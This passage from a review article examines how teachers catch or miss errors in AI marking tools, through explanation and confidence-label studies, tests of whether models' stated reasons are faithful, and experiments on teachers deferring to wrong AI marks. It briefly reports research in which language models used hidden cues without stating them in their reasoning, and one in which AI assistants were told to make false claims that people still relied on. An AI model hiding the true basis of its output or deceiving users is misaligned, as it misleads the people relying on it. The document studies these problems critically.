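Both kinds of explanation slowed tutors down, from about 6 seconds per item with the label alone to 10 to 12 seconds. Even with explanations, neither tutors nor the other participants reached the 80% they would have scored by accepting every label. A real tool would not come with a known accuracy of 80%, though. The researchers had also made the first five labels right so that early mistakes would not put participants off, which probably made people more trusting than they would be with an AI that might fail on the first item.

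### The "paradox of expertise"

The 47 trained tutors did worse with AI than the other 48 participants, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Chen and colleagues, whose subtitle refers to a "paradox of expertise", conclude that experts overrule good advice while novices gain by following it.

The tutors were not obviously experts at this task. Their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the others. Without AI, the tutors scored 70% and the others 71%, while calling every piece of praise effective would have scored 65%. Both groups had just taken the same short course on praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors started with.

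The tutors did rely on the AI less. Across the four interfaces with AI, they rejected an average of 18% of its right labels and 30% of its wrong ones, while the others rejected 11% and 20%. Because the AI was usually right, rejecting more of its labels lowered the tutors' accuracy. Their training may have given them confidence without better judgment, but age or familiarity with online studies could also explain the difference. The evidence that the AI helped one group more than the other is also weak, because the direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.34).

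A teacher with 20 years' experience may be much better than these tutors at judging pupils' work, and could have good reason to overrule a tool that is right 80% of the time. Neither group in this experiment was that accurate, so its results are weak evidence about such a teacher.

### Step-by-step reasons for maths marks

Explanations look more useful in a study of maths marking in Singapore. For *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) built a marking system that uses OpenAI's o3 model in six roles. The first picks out the marking rules that apply to a question, and the second turns them into a rubric. The third and fourth mark the answer separately, the fifth settles any disagreements, and the sixth labels the result as high or low confidence.

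On 2,000 typed answers from primary pupils, the system agreed closely with marks that a senior teacher had verified (kappa of 0.97 for one-mark questions and 0.94 for longer ones). Teachers who marked the same answers during their normal work did about as well as the system on questions worth one or two marks but worse on harder ones. On four-mark questions, the system gave exactly the right mark 84% of the time, compared with 72% for the teachers. As with the Saudi computer graphics exam, detailed marking rules probably helped, so these figures may not apply to essays.

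Fourteen primary maths teachers then used the system on 32 other answers, 16 with a summary explanation and 16 with a staged one. In one example, a pupil names the correct angle but writes its letters in lower case and gets 0 out of 1. The summary explanation is that the angle is correct but the letters should be capitals. The staged explanation also includes the rubric, the decision on each criterion and the marking rule about capital letters.

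The AI marked four of the 16 answers in each set incorrectly. Teachers could mark an answer themselves without seeing the AI's mark, or look at the AI's mark and then accept or change it. The table covers only the AI marks that teachers looked at.

| Explanation | Confidence label | Wrong marks changed | Right marks changed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 57% | 5% | 12.1 |
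| Staged | Low | 62% | 14% | 4.6 |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% | 5.0 |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% | 1.9 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of wrong marks that teachers changed divided by the share of right marks they changed. A ratio of 1 would mean that teachers changed the same share of each, so their changes would not help identify which marks were wrong. With both confidence labels combined, the ratio was 11.5 for staged explanations and 4.6 for summaries.

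If one mark in ten is wrong, which is about the system's average error rate in the test on 2,000 answers, the odds that any given mark is wrong are 1 to 9. With these ratios, the odds rise to 11.5 to 9 when a teacher changes a mark after a staged explanation, which means a 56% chance that the mark was wrong. After a summary, they rise to only 4.6 to 9, or a 34% chance. About two in three changes made after summaries would therefore replace a right mark with a wrong one.

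The higher ratio does not mean that staged explanations helped teachers find more errors. Teachers with staged explanations changed fewer wrong marks than teachers with summaries did, at both confidence levels. They did better on the ratio because they left many more right marks alone. Take 100 high-confidence marks, 10 of them wrong, and assume that teachers always correct a wrong mark when they change it:

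- With staged explanations, teachers would correct about 6 wrong marks and spoil 4 or 5 right ones, leaving about 9 wrong.
- With summaries, they would correct about 6 wrong marks and spoil about 12 right ones, leaving about 15 wrong.

Accepting every mark would leave 10 wrong. On these figures, staged explanations are better than summaries but barely better than no review. Teachers who knew that the tool was right 90% of the time might change fewer marks than teachers did in the study, where a quarter of the marks were wrong.

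By the same measure, the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a ratio of about 1.7 with labels alone and 1.6 with written reasons. The results may differ because the explanations in the Singapore study were easier to check. A maths teacher can look for a missing unit or a lower-case letter in the pupil's answer and compare it with the official rule, but it is harder to judge whether praise sounds sincere. The Singapore teachers were also far more experienced, with an average of 12 years in teaching and marking.

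Interviews suggest why staged explanations led teachers to leave more marks unchanged, including wrong ones. One teacher thought the AI's mark was probably correct because it was using the correct rubric and guideline. But a marker can misapply a good rubric. In the test on 2,000 answers, about a fifth of the system's errors came from marking agents not following their instructions, often by giving credit for an intermediate number that the pupil had not labelled. Teachers who saw summaries were more inclined to check the pupil's working themselves, because the summary left them unsure why the AI had given the mark.

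The teachers rated summaries slightly higher than staged explanations for trust and ease of understanding, but they accepted more marks when they were given staged explanations.

Staged explanations had uses besides catching errors. One teacher said they would let teachers show a parent exactly where a mark came from. Another had misremembered a recently changed rule about units, and the explanation's extract from the guidelines corrected the mistake, which improved the teacher's own marking.

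The study by Uma and colleagues was small. It had at most 56 decisions about wrong marks for each kind of explanation (14 teachers and four wrong marks each), and fewer in practice, because teachers sometimes marked answers without looking at the AI's mark. The researchers report no margin of error for the two ratios. The education company Geniebook funded the research, supplied the data and employed two of the three authors. It also employed the 14 teachers, who took part during their normal duties. The researchers assured the teachers that their answers would not affect their jobs, and the company had no veto over publication. Even so, repeating the study independently with other teachers would be more useful than further analysing the data from these 14.

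### Confidence labels

A confidence label is simpler than an explanation because it shows only the tool's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. If low confidence is a reliable sign of mistakes, teachers can focus on checking the low-confidence outputs.

The labels had a large effect on the Singapore teachers. With staged explanations, they accepted 84% of high-confidence marks without re-marking and 48% of low-confidence ones. With summaries, they accepted 73% and 38%. The drops of 36 and 35 points are practically the same, although Uma and colleagues say the results support their prediction that the labels would matter more with staged explanations.

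Teachers had good reason to accept low-confidence marks less often. In each set of 16 answers, 11 of the 13 high-confidence marks were right, compared with one of the three low-confidence marks. A teacher who ignored the explanations and changed only the low-confidence marks would have changed two of the four wrong marks and one of the 12 right ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. That is better than the ratio for teachers with summaries, but this teacher would have missed the other two wrong marks, which were labelled high-confidence.

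The researchers chose this mix of answers for the experiment, so it does not show how accurate the labels are in ordinary use. They do not report how often high-confidence marks were right among the 2,000 answers, which a school would need to know before letting teachers skip the high-confidence cases. One teacher asked, "If your AI isn't 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?" That is a fair question, although an imperfect label can still be useful. Another teacher took low confidence to mean that the AI had made a mistake, but one low-confidence mark in each set was right.

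Even accurate information about reliability may not change how teachers want to use a tool. Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, in *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, showed a prototype for marking university essays to seven teaching assistants at KU Leuven in Belgium. The prototype gave a score and a written reason for each criterion, a graph of the AI's confidence, and a quality report on how well its scores had matched human scores in earlier years. Three of the seven wanted to use AI for form, such as language and referencing, and to judge content themselves. One said of the form criteria, "You can almost blindly accept it." The three still wanted this division after the researchers told them that, in the quality report, the AI agreed with human markers less on language than on content.

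The assistants may have had a reason that the report did not cover. A wrong score for language might matter less than one for argument, or they might have thought human markers were the inconsistent ones on language. But blindly accepting the tool's scores is a poor response to evidence that it does worse on a criterion. The session was a design discussion and did not test whether the assistants would have caught mistakes.

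Four of the seven also complained about how much they had to read. Each reason was short, but there was one for every criterion, and one assistant said that the tool would not save time because of this. Wang and colleagues had found no increase in mental effort from explanations, so the burden probably depends on their number and length. If reading them takes as long as marking the essay, teachers are likely to skip either the explanations or the tool.

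### Whether the stated reason produced the score

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the output. An explanation can be sensible and even true without being faithful. For example, a model might mark an essay down mostly because it is short, but explain the mark by saying that the argument needs more evidence. The essay may well need more evidence, but a longer essay with the same weakness would have got a better mark.

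Before building their system, Uma and colleagues watched teachers mark and saw two teachers give the same answer the same mark, though only one was applying the right rule. Both took one mark off, one because the units were missing and the other because the units were missing and the answer was in the wrong form. When another pupil got the units right but the form wrong, the first teacher gave full marks, which a senior teacher ruled was a mistake.

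*Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) describes research in which language models used hidden cues to reach an answer but did not mention the cues in their stated reasoning. It also describes later research that found the same omission in models designed to reason step by step.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested whether language models' explanations were faithful to what had influenced their scores. They had nine models score the quality of the teacher's feedback in transcripts of maths lessons from 1 to 7, and list the ten sentences that had influenced each score most. The researchers then deleted those sentences one at a time and had the model score the transcript again. If the sentences were decisive, the score should have changed a good deal. Deleting all ten changed the average score by only about 0.2 points or less for eight of the models, and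 by about 0.4 for the largest, Qwen3 235B. Deleting random sentences had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried it, so the listed sentences had some influence, but not much.

This test may understate how faithful the models' explanations were. Some deletions raised the score and others lowered it, so the changes partly cancel out when averaged. Each transcript also covered 15 minutes of a lesson, so a score could reasonably depend on the whole discussion rather than on any ten sentences. The models also scored the transcripts poorly, and none had a smaller average error than a program that gives every transcript the same middling score. A more accurate model might give more faithful explanations.

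Bueno and colleagues recommend a statistical method called SHAP, which estimates how much each sentence contributes to a score without asking the model for its reasons. They applied it to older kinds of language model that they had trained for the task. Deleting a sentence that SHAP picked moved the score by 0.018 points on average, compared with 0.017 for sentences that the nine models themselves named. The trained models gave nearly every transcript a similar score, so a change of the same size is larger relative to the spread of their scores. The two methods had only one or two of their ten sentences in common.

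Separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and relevance can also mislead teachers about how a tool reached its total score. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 small open models as they scored answers from an English test for Taiwanese students. They found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to particular criteria, then strengthened one pattern at a time to see how the score changed. When an answer had bad grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern should have affected the score more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern, but the difference was only about 2% of the effect. These models seem to have based their scores mostly on one overall assessment, even though they held some separate information about each criterion. If a tool built on such a model reported a low mark for grammar, a teacher could not assume that grammar had lowered the total.

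The models were far smaller than the ones behind most commercial tools and had no training in following instructions. Huang and colleagues chose them as a baseline for later comparisons, so the result justifies testing marking tools for this problem but doesn't show that they all have it.

A teacher can still make good use of an explanation that may not be faithful. If the explanation for a lost mark is that the pupil left out the dollar sign, the teacher can check the answer and whether the rubric deducts a mark for that. Whether the deduction is justified doesn't depend on how the model reached it. This works best when the rubric specifies the exact deduction for each fault. The Singapore system has an advantage here because its markers have instructions to decide on each criterion first and then calculate the total from those decisions by a fixed rule. If they follow the instructions,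 the staged explanation shows how they reached the total, although not why the model judged that a criterion was met. With an essay, a teacher may agree that the argument needs more evidence but not know whether to deduct two marks or ten.

People seem to be more forgiving of disagreement between explanations when the explanations come from humans rather than models. In a study described in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), participants saw pairs of explanations about the same student that disagreed to different degrees. Participants trusted explanations from models less as the disagreement grew, but their trust stayed level when the same explanations came from human teaching assistants.

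Yet human markers may also decide on a grade first and find reasons for it afterwards. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026), an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop paper, examined this possibility with ten expert tutors who marked narrative essays. The tutors scored ten criteria, such as plot and description, and identified the passages that supported each score. The researchers combined these scores and passages into a reconstructed total. Removing a criterion could change the total a lot, but removing the cited passages hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that the passages may be mainly justifications that tutors added afterwards.

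That conclusion does not follow, because the formula for the total largely guarantees the result. Suppose a tutor scores an essay's plot 3 out of 4 and cites three passages. The formula gives each passage the value 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, so their average is also 0.75. If one passage is removed, the average of the other two is still 0.75. The value falls to zero only if every passage for that criterion is removed. The calculation always uses the tutors' original scores, so it can't show what they would have given an essay without those passages. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they did not study what causes tutors' decisions.

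A test like the one Bueno and colleagues ran on language models would show directly whether people deserve the extra trust they get when their explanations disagree. Researchers could remove or rewrite the passages that a tutor had cited, ask other tutors to mark the new version, and compare how much the marks changed for human and AI markers.

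## Experiments on whether teachers catch AI's mistakes

The Singapore maths teachers changed roughly six in ten of the wrong AI marks they looked at. Every suggested mark in that study came from the AI, so we can't tell whether they would have done better or worse with a colleague's wrong marks. A much larger experiment in Greece made that comparison by giving teachers the same wrong mark under two labels.

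### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek school teachers one piece of student work each, matched to their subject area. Each piece already had an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI grading system had.

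The student had given five answers, and a list showed which were right. Four were right in the harsh version, so the work deserved 8, and one was right in the lenient version, so it deserved 2. Teachers then entered the mark they thought fair. They hardly needed to know the subject to see the mistake, since they could count the right answers and compare the total with the AI's mark.

The researchers measured each teacher's error as the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had an error of 3 points.

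| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average error left, colleague's mark | Average error left, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or changed it to 8, the averages would mean that 46 in 100 kept the colleague's mark and 53 in 100 kept the AI's.

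Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger. They divide the difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, by the 1.38 points of error left under the colleague's label. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. It is a little surprising that adjustment raises the estimate by half, since random assignment should make the two groups similar, but both figures are well inside the interval. The AI label probably did make teachers correct less, though the effect could be small.

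For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference. But the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the study doesn't show that teachers treat the two sources alike when a mark is too generous. The evidence that the direction of the mistake matters is also weaker than the headline result suggests. The two estimates differ by 0.41 points, and if they are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −0.15 to 0.96. However, Goulas and colleagues report that an analysis of both versions together found a significant difference.

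Teachers left larger errors in lenient marks than in harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given the marks. Some accounts nevertheless treat the lenient version as a success. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, wrote that teachers returned the inflated mark to its fair level, and the original article says they fully closed the gap.

The average error remaining in each of the four groups was 46% to 64% of the original three points, even though the right answers had already been counted for the teachers. This seems more worrying than the difference between the labels. However, no group marked the work without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the suggested 5. Even without a suggestion, some teachers might give more than 2 out of 10 for one right answer in five because the student had attempted the others.

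Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered the experiment in advance, in a public entry titled *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. They planned two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label, and did not mention harsh and lenient marks. They must have decided to compare harsh and lenient marks before teachers took part, because they assigned them at random. But the entry does not show that they expected the label to matter only for harsh marks, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

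### Why a harsh machine might be more convincing

In Monash Business School's article *AI blind spot* (August 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou explains, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence comes from ratings that teachers gave after entering their mark. They used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate whoever had given the mark of 5 on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for that mark.

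Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. They multiplied the AI label's effect on teachers' ratings of the marker's ability by the increase in remaining error associated with a higher rating. For harsh marks, the product was 0.22 points, or 73% of the 0.30-point effect. The same calculation for ratings of responsibility gave about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two ratings overlap.

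The explanation works only if the AI label raised teachers' ratings of the marker's ability. But Goulas and colleagues also report that, on average, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, for both harsh and lenient marks. If the label lowered the rating, the product can be positive only if lower ratings went with larger errors. Teachers would then have left more of the error in place when they rated the marker as less able, which is nearly the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. Goulas and colleagues do not reconcile these results.

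Another possibility, suggested by the average ratings, is that teachers were quicker to correct a colleague who seemed unfair than to correct a machine. They rated the AI about the same whether its mark was harsh or lenient, but harshness seems to have lowered their ratings of the colleague. The gap in the colleague's favour was also smaller for harsh marks.

The order of the questions adds to the doubt. Teachers who have just accepted a mark have a reason to rate the marker as capable, because a low rating would mean admitting a mistake. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and propose experiments that vary what teachers are shown about the AI's accuracy record, which would test the explanation much better.

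Unfavourable AI output can lower the marks teachers give even when the output is not itself a mark. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers assessed the same Chinese course paper, accompanied by a report from a fictitious AI detector, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The average mark was 73 out of 100 when the estimate was 7% and 61 when it was 87%. When the 87% report also came with four ordinary sentences highlighted in red and a prompt to review them, the average fell to 52. The same addition to the 7% report made no significant difference.

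Some of this drop may be reasonable, since a teacher who thinks AI wrote a paper might give less credit for originality. But ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.5 out of 7 with the mildest report to 2.9 with the most alarming, and an argument is equally logical whoever wrote it. The contrast between 7% and 87% was deliberately extreme, and only 16 of the teachers had used such a detector before. Du and colleagues had no group that heard the same suspicion from a colleague, so although marks fell after a machine's warning, the results don't show whether a person's warning would have had less effect.

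### Which teachers deferred to the AI

In the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among four groups of teachers:

- those younger than 51 (0.46 points)
- those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44)
- those who taught humanities (0.53)
- those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49)

The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for some groups overlap, for example those for older and younger teachers. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if the true effects are equal.

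The technology result also depends on an unusually high cutoff between more and less confident teachers. The median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so many of the "less confident" teachers must still have rated themselves quite highly.

According to Monash Business School, the younger, better-qualified and more confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. These figures don't show that, because they measure only how much the error teachers left differed between the two labels. For example, younger teachers might leave an error of 1.0 points with a colleague's mark and 1.4 with an AI's, while older teachers leave 1.7 with both. The label would then affect only the younger teachers, but they would still correct the AI's mark more than the older teachers would.

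Teachers' experience made no clear difference to the effect of the label. Those in the sample had worked for 20 years on average, and they were older and more likely to hold a doctorate than Greek teachers in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more direct test of whether experience helps people resist a machine's mistakes. In that study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

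### Stated distrust and actual deference

The Greek teachers leaned against AI marking. At the end of the survey, on the scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for its ethical acceptability. They were neutral on whether it could grade fairly (0.03). Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, which suggests they were more comfortable with it as a planning aid.

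Megalokonomou told Dolan that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant and that "if anything, it went the other way." This fairly describes the averages. As a group, teachers were reluctant to use AI for grading and rated it below a colleague, yet they corrected its harsh marks less. But the same individuals may not have done both. The most distrustful teachers may have corrected the AI's mark fully while the more trusting ones left it alone. Goulas and colleagues could check this by comparing the corrections of willing and unwilling teachers within the group that saw the AI label.

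Teachers can also be unwilling to let AI grade without believing that its marks are wrong. Three in four of the written comments with reservations were about moral blind spots, such as AI's inability to take account of an illness or a difficult home. One teacher asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. A teacher with moral objections like these can still expect a computer to add up five answers correctly. Teachers may have deferred to the AI because they expected this, although the list of answers should have been enough to correct their expectation.

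Attitudes also did not match behaviour in a study where ignoring the source did no harm. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received feedback from an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model on a learning goal for mathematics, without knowing which had written it. They guessed the source correctly only 36% to 46% of the time, and their guesses were related to the feedback's length, not its quality. Trainees rated the model's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it, but their beliefs about the source made no detectable difference to their use of feedback when they revised their learning goals. They used the model's feedback most (52%), and only the quality of the feedback, as coded by the researchers, was significantly associated with use.

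In that study, trainees' behaviour was better calibrated than their opinions. Experiments with people in general have found the reverse. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from AI assistants, some of which were instructed to make false claims. Participants who never learned the right answers relied on bad assistants as much as on good ones, even though in one experiment they rated the bad assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive.

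A trainee revising a learning goal can see whether a suggestion improves it, but someone checking a claim often can't tell whether it is right and has to rely on a general impression of the assistant. This may be why the quality of the AI's output affected what people did in the first case but not in the second. It doesn't explain the Greek result, since those teachers could have worked out the right mark from the list.

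### Trust that follows agreement

Teachers seldom find out whether a tool was right about a particular pupil, so they need some other sign of its accuracy, such as whether it agrees with them. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues studied this with 59 trainee teachers in China. (The earlier experiment on classroom dialogue, which also had 59 trainees, was a separate study.) Each trainee predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts about each student, such as earlier grades, absences and weekly study time. A statistical model trained on student records also predicted the grades. Half the trainees saw the model's prediction first, and the others made their own prediction and could then revise it. No trainee learned the actual grades during the task.

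After each prediction, trainees rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision from 1 to 7.

| | Trust when they agreed | Trust when they disagreed | Error when they agreed | Error when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's prediction first | 6.04 | 4.41 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Made their own prediction first | 5.89 | 4.12 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Trust was more than 1.6 points lower when trainees and the AI disagreed. Wang and colleagues stress that trust stayed above the midpoint of 4, so trainees did not dismiss the AI after a disagreement. The table gives the errors in trainees' decisions, so it doesn't show how accurate the AI was when the two disagreed. In the group that saw the AI's prediction at the start, agreement may have produced trust, or trainees may have adopted the predictions they already trusted.

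Losing some trust after a disagreement can be reasonable. Suppose a teacher and a tool each predict whether 100 pupils will pass. As in the example of the 100 exam essays, the teacher is right 70% of the time and the tool 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the tool is right 90% of the time, but when they disagree, it is right only 63% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the tool may be wrong. But the teacher is right in only 37% of the disagreements, so a teacher who always sides with their own judgment will be wrong in most of them.

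Agreement between a teacher and a tool is useless as evidence that the tool is right when both make the same mistakes. If a teacher is right about 70 of 100 pupils, a tool that always gives the teacher's own answer will agree on all 100 but be right about only 70, while a tool that is always right will agree on only 70. A teacher who trusts whichever tool agrees more often will choose the worse one. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry in marking, since both human markers and AI models gave higher marks to longer essays in the psychology study by Corsi and colleagues. If a teacher and a tool both give length too much weight, their agreement that a long essay is good is weak evidence that it is.

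People seem to use agreement this way when they have no better evidence. In an experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who got no feedback trusted advisers who often agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. Participants who learned the right answers trusted accurate advisers more, though on average people still preferred advisers who agreed with them. Lu and Yin (2021) found a similar pattern with AI in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. When people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on whether it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This effect changed once they learned how well the model had performed overall.

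Wang and colleagues recommend that designers look for ways to make users perceive more consistency between themselves and the AI. For cases of frequent conflict, they suggest timely feedback that users can interpret. This could be useful if it helps a teacher see who is right. But increasing perceived agreement would be a mistake as a general aim, because a supplier could achieve it by making a tool echo its users. Teachers would then trust the tool more while learning less from it.

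### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A teacher who has seen the AI give an essay 14 may find it hard to consider giving it 9. One possible solution is for teachers to decide before seeing the AI's answer. In the grade-prediction experiment, the order had no significant effect on trainees' errors overall. When trainees disagreed with the AI, those who had predicted first made smaller errors on average (0.82 against 0.99), but this difference could have been due to chance. Trainees who predicted first were also less confident. This may not be a drawback, because greater confidence was associated with larger errors in one of the researchers' analyses.

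The researchers in that experiment did not control when the AI was wrong, so it was not designed to show whether judging first protects people from bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) did control this, in an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Yan assigned 80 to judge first, 80 to see the AI's recommendation first, and 80 to work without AI, then excluded some for inattention or very fast answers, leaving 218.

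The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios. For each, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One scenario was about a student who rarely volunteered in class but took notes and completed tasks. The good recommendation was to avoid treating silence as a lack of engagement. The misleading one was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the student's engagement was low. Each trainee with AI received six good recommendations and six misleading ones, all in the same professional style.

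| | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice: final answer right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Misleading advice: final answer right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied both the plan and the reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, judging before seeing it raised trainees' share of right answers by 16 percentage points. Trainees who judged first did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. When the advice was right, the order made no clear difference, and roughly a third of final answers were still wrong. Both groups therefore relied too little on good advice as well as too much on bad advice.

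Yan could count changes of mind only in the group that answered before seeing the advice. That group switched from a wrong answer to a right one after good advice in 19.5% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one after misleading advice in 10.3%.

Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is right. On the raw figures, it gains 16.2 points when the advice is wrong and loses 1 point when it is right, so it would help overall unless the tool is right more than about 94% of the time. But after Yan's adjustment for trainees' earlier performance, the estimated loss when the advice is right is about 4 or 5 points, which lowers the threshold to roughly 78%. The results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 12 points, so the threshold is very uncertain. Judging first also takes time, since a teacher who marks every essay before looking at the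 AI's score has saved no marking.

It is unclear why judging first helped. The trainees who did so had to work out an answer, commit to it and compare it with the advice, and any of these steps might have helped. The review steps also differed slightly between the groups, as the trainees who saw the advice first got a prompt to reread the scenario before their final answer. This should have helped them if it had any effect. The same experts reviewed both the answer key and the AI recommendations, and Yan acknowledges that some scenarios were open to other reasonable interpretations.

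In both groups, trainees' confidence averaged 77% when their answer was right and about 64% when it was wrong, so a trainee who rechecked only the answers that felt doubtful would have missed many errors. Two weeks later, trainees answered six new scenarios without AI. The group that had judged first scored 47%, compared with 41% for the group that had seen the advice first and 45% for the group without AI, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

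### From a single exercise to a pile of marking

All the suggested marks in the Greek experiment were wrong, so it could test only whether teachers accept wrong marks. A teacher who ignored every suggestion and counted the right answers would have scored perfectly, even if the same habit led them to reject a good tool's marks on harder work. The experiment shows that many teachers accept some mistakes they could have caught. Researchers also need to see what teachers do with correct marks to find out whether their trust matches a tool's reliability.

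The exercise was also easier than real marking because the list of right and wrong answers removed most of the checking. A teacher marking an essay has to find the fault as well as correct the mark. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could increase reliance on the AI or prompt more independent judgment. Lee and See's findings about divided attention suggest that teachers could miss more mistakes in real marking, at least with a reliable tool.

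A whole class, though, gives a teacher information that a single script can't. If a tool marks thirty scripts three points too low, the results will look surprising and some students will complain. Few will complain about marks that are three points too high. Lenient mistakes may therefore go uncorrected more often than harsh ones, whatever teachers do when they first see the mark. The Greek teachers had no class results or student complaints to go on, and little reason to take great care. The whole survey took a median of 7.2 minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

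Logs from marking tools are more realistic, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which outputs were wrong. In *CoGrader* (2025), a study of a tool for marking project reports, instructors changed or overrode an average of 64% of the AI's scores and comments when they used one of its features. The researchers take this as evidence of deliberate and selective use. It shows that the instructors did not accept everything, unlike some of the Greek teachers, who seem to have done so. But the instructors could have been fixing bad comments, making good ones worse or rewording them to suit their preferences.

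Teachers who overrule an AI can easily make things worse. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* describes medical teachers who classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, with an AI's classification for comparison. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they matched the experts only 29.4% of the time. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but the disagreements probably also included many of the hardest questions. Because there were several categories, the teacher and the AI could also both have been wrong. Even so, not all of these disagreements are signs of good oversight.

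Two registered trials could fill some of these gaps. In the first, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work with no AI, with an AI mark, or with an AI mark and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks would be right and others wrong, to show whether teachers can tell them apart. The group without AI would show how far teachers' marks differ from the fair mark when they work alone. The trial was due to end in January 2026.

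AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) describes the second trial, which uses real handwritten scripts and a planned 3,000 teachers. A third of them mark without AI, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant set up to be either fair or harsh. The researchers also vary the student names on the scripts to test whether AI strengthens or weakens any bias connected with them. The trial was due to finish in July 2026, but the Monash article in August still described research on AI and grading bias as a future project. Neither trial seems to have reported results by early December 2026.

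## Classroom trials of whether the tools improve learning

In the six-country survey, teachers who expected more benefit from AI trusted it more, so it matters whether the benefit is real. Accurate output doesn't guarantee it, because a pupil who copies a chatbot's correct solutions may learn nothing. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe the same experiment in *One Click Away* and report that a version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

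Even correct output may not help pupils learn, because they may ignore it or it may replace something that would have taught them more. Researchers can measure the effect on learning with a randomised trial, in which chance decides which classes get the tool. Without random assignment, a difference between classes might come from differences between teachers who choose to use AI and those who don't.

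Trials usually report effects in standard deviations, which make results from different tests easier to compare. Suppose exam marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is then about 4 marks, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. A loss of 0.37 is about 5.5 marks and would move the same pupil to about the 36th. For comparison, Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3. The unit depends on how spread out the marks are, so in a selective class with a standard deviation of 8, the same 4 marks would be a gain of 0.5.

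### Feedback that teaching assistants could accept or reject

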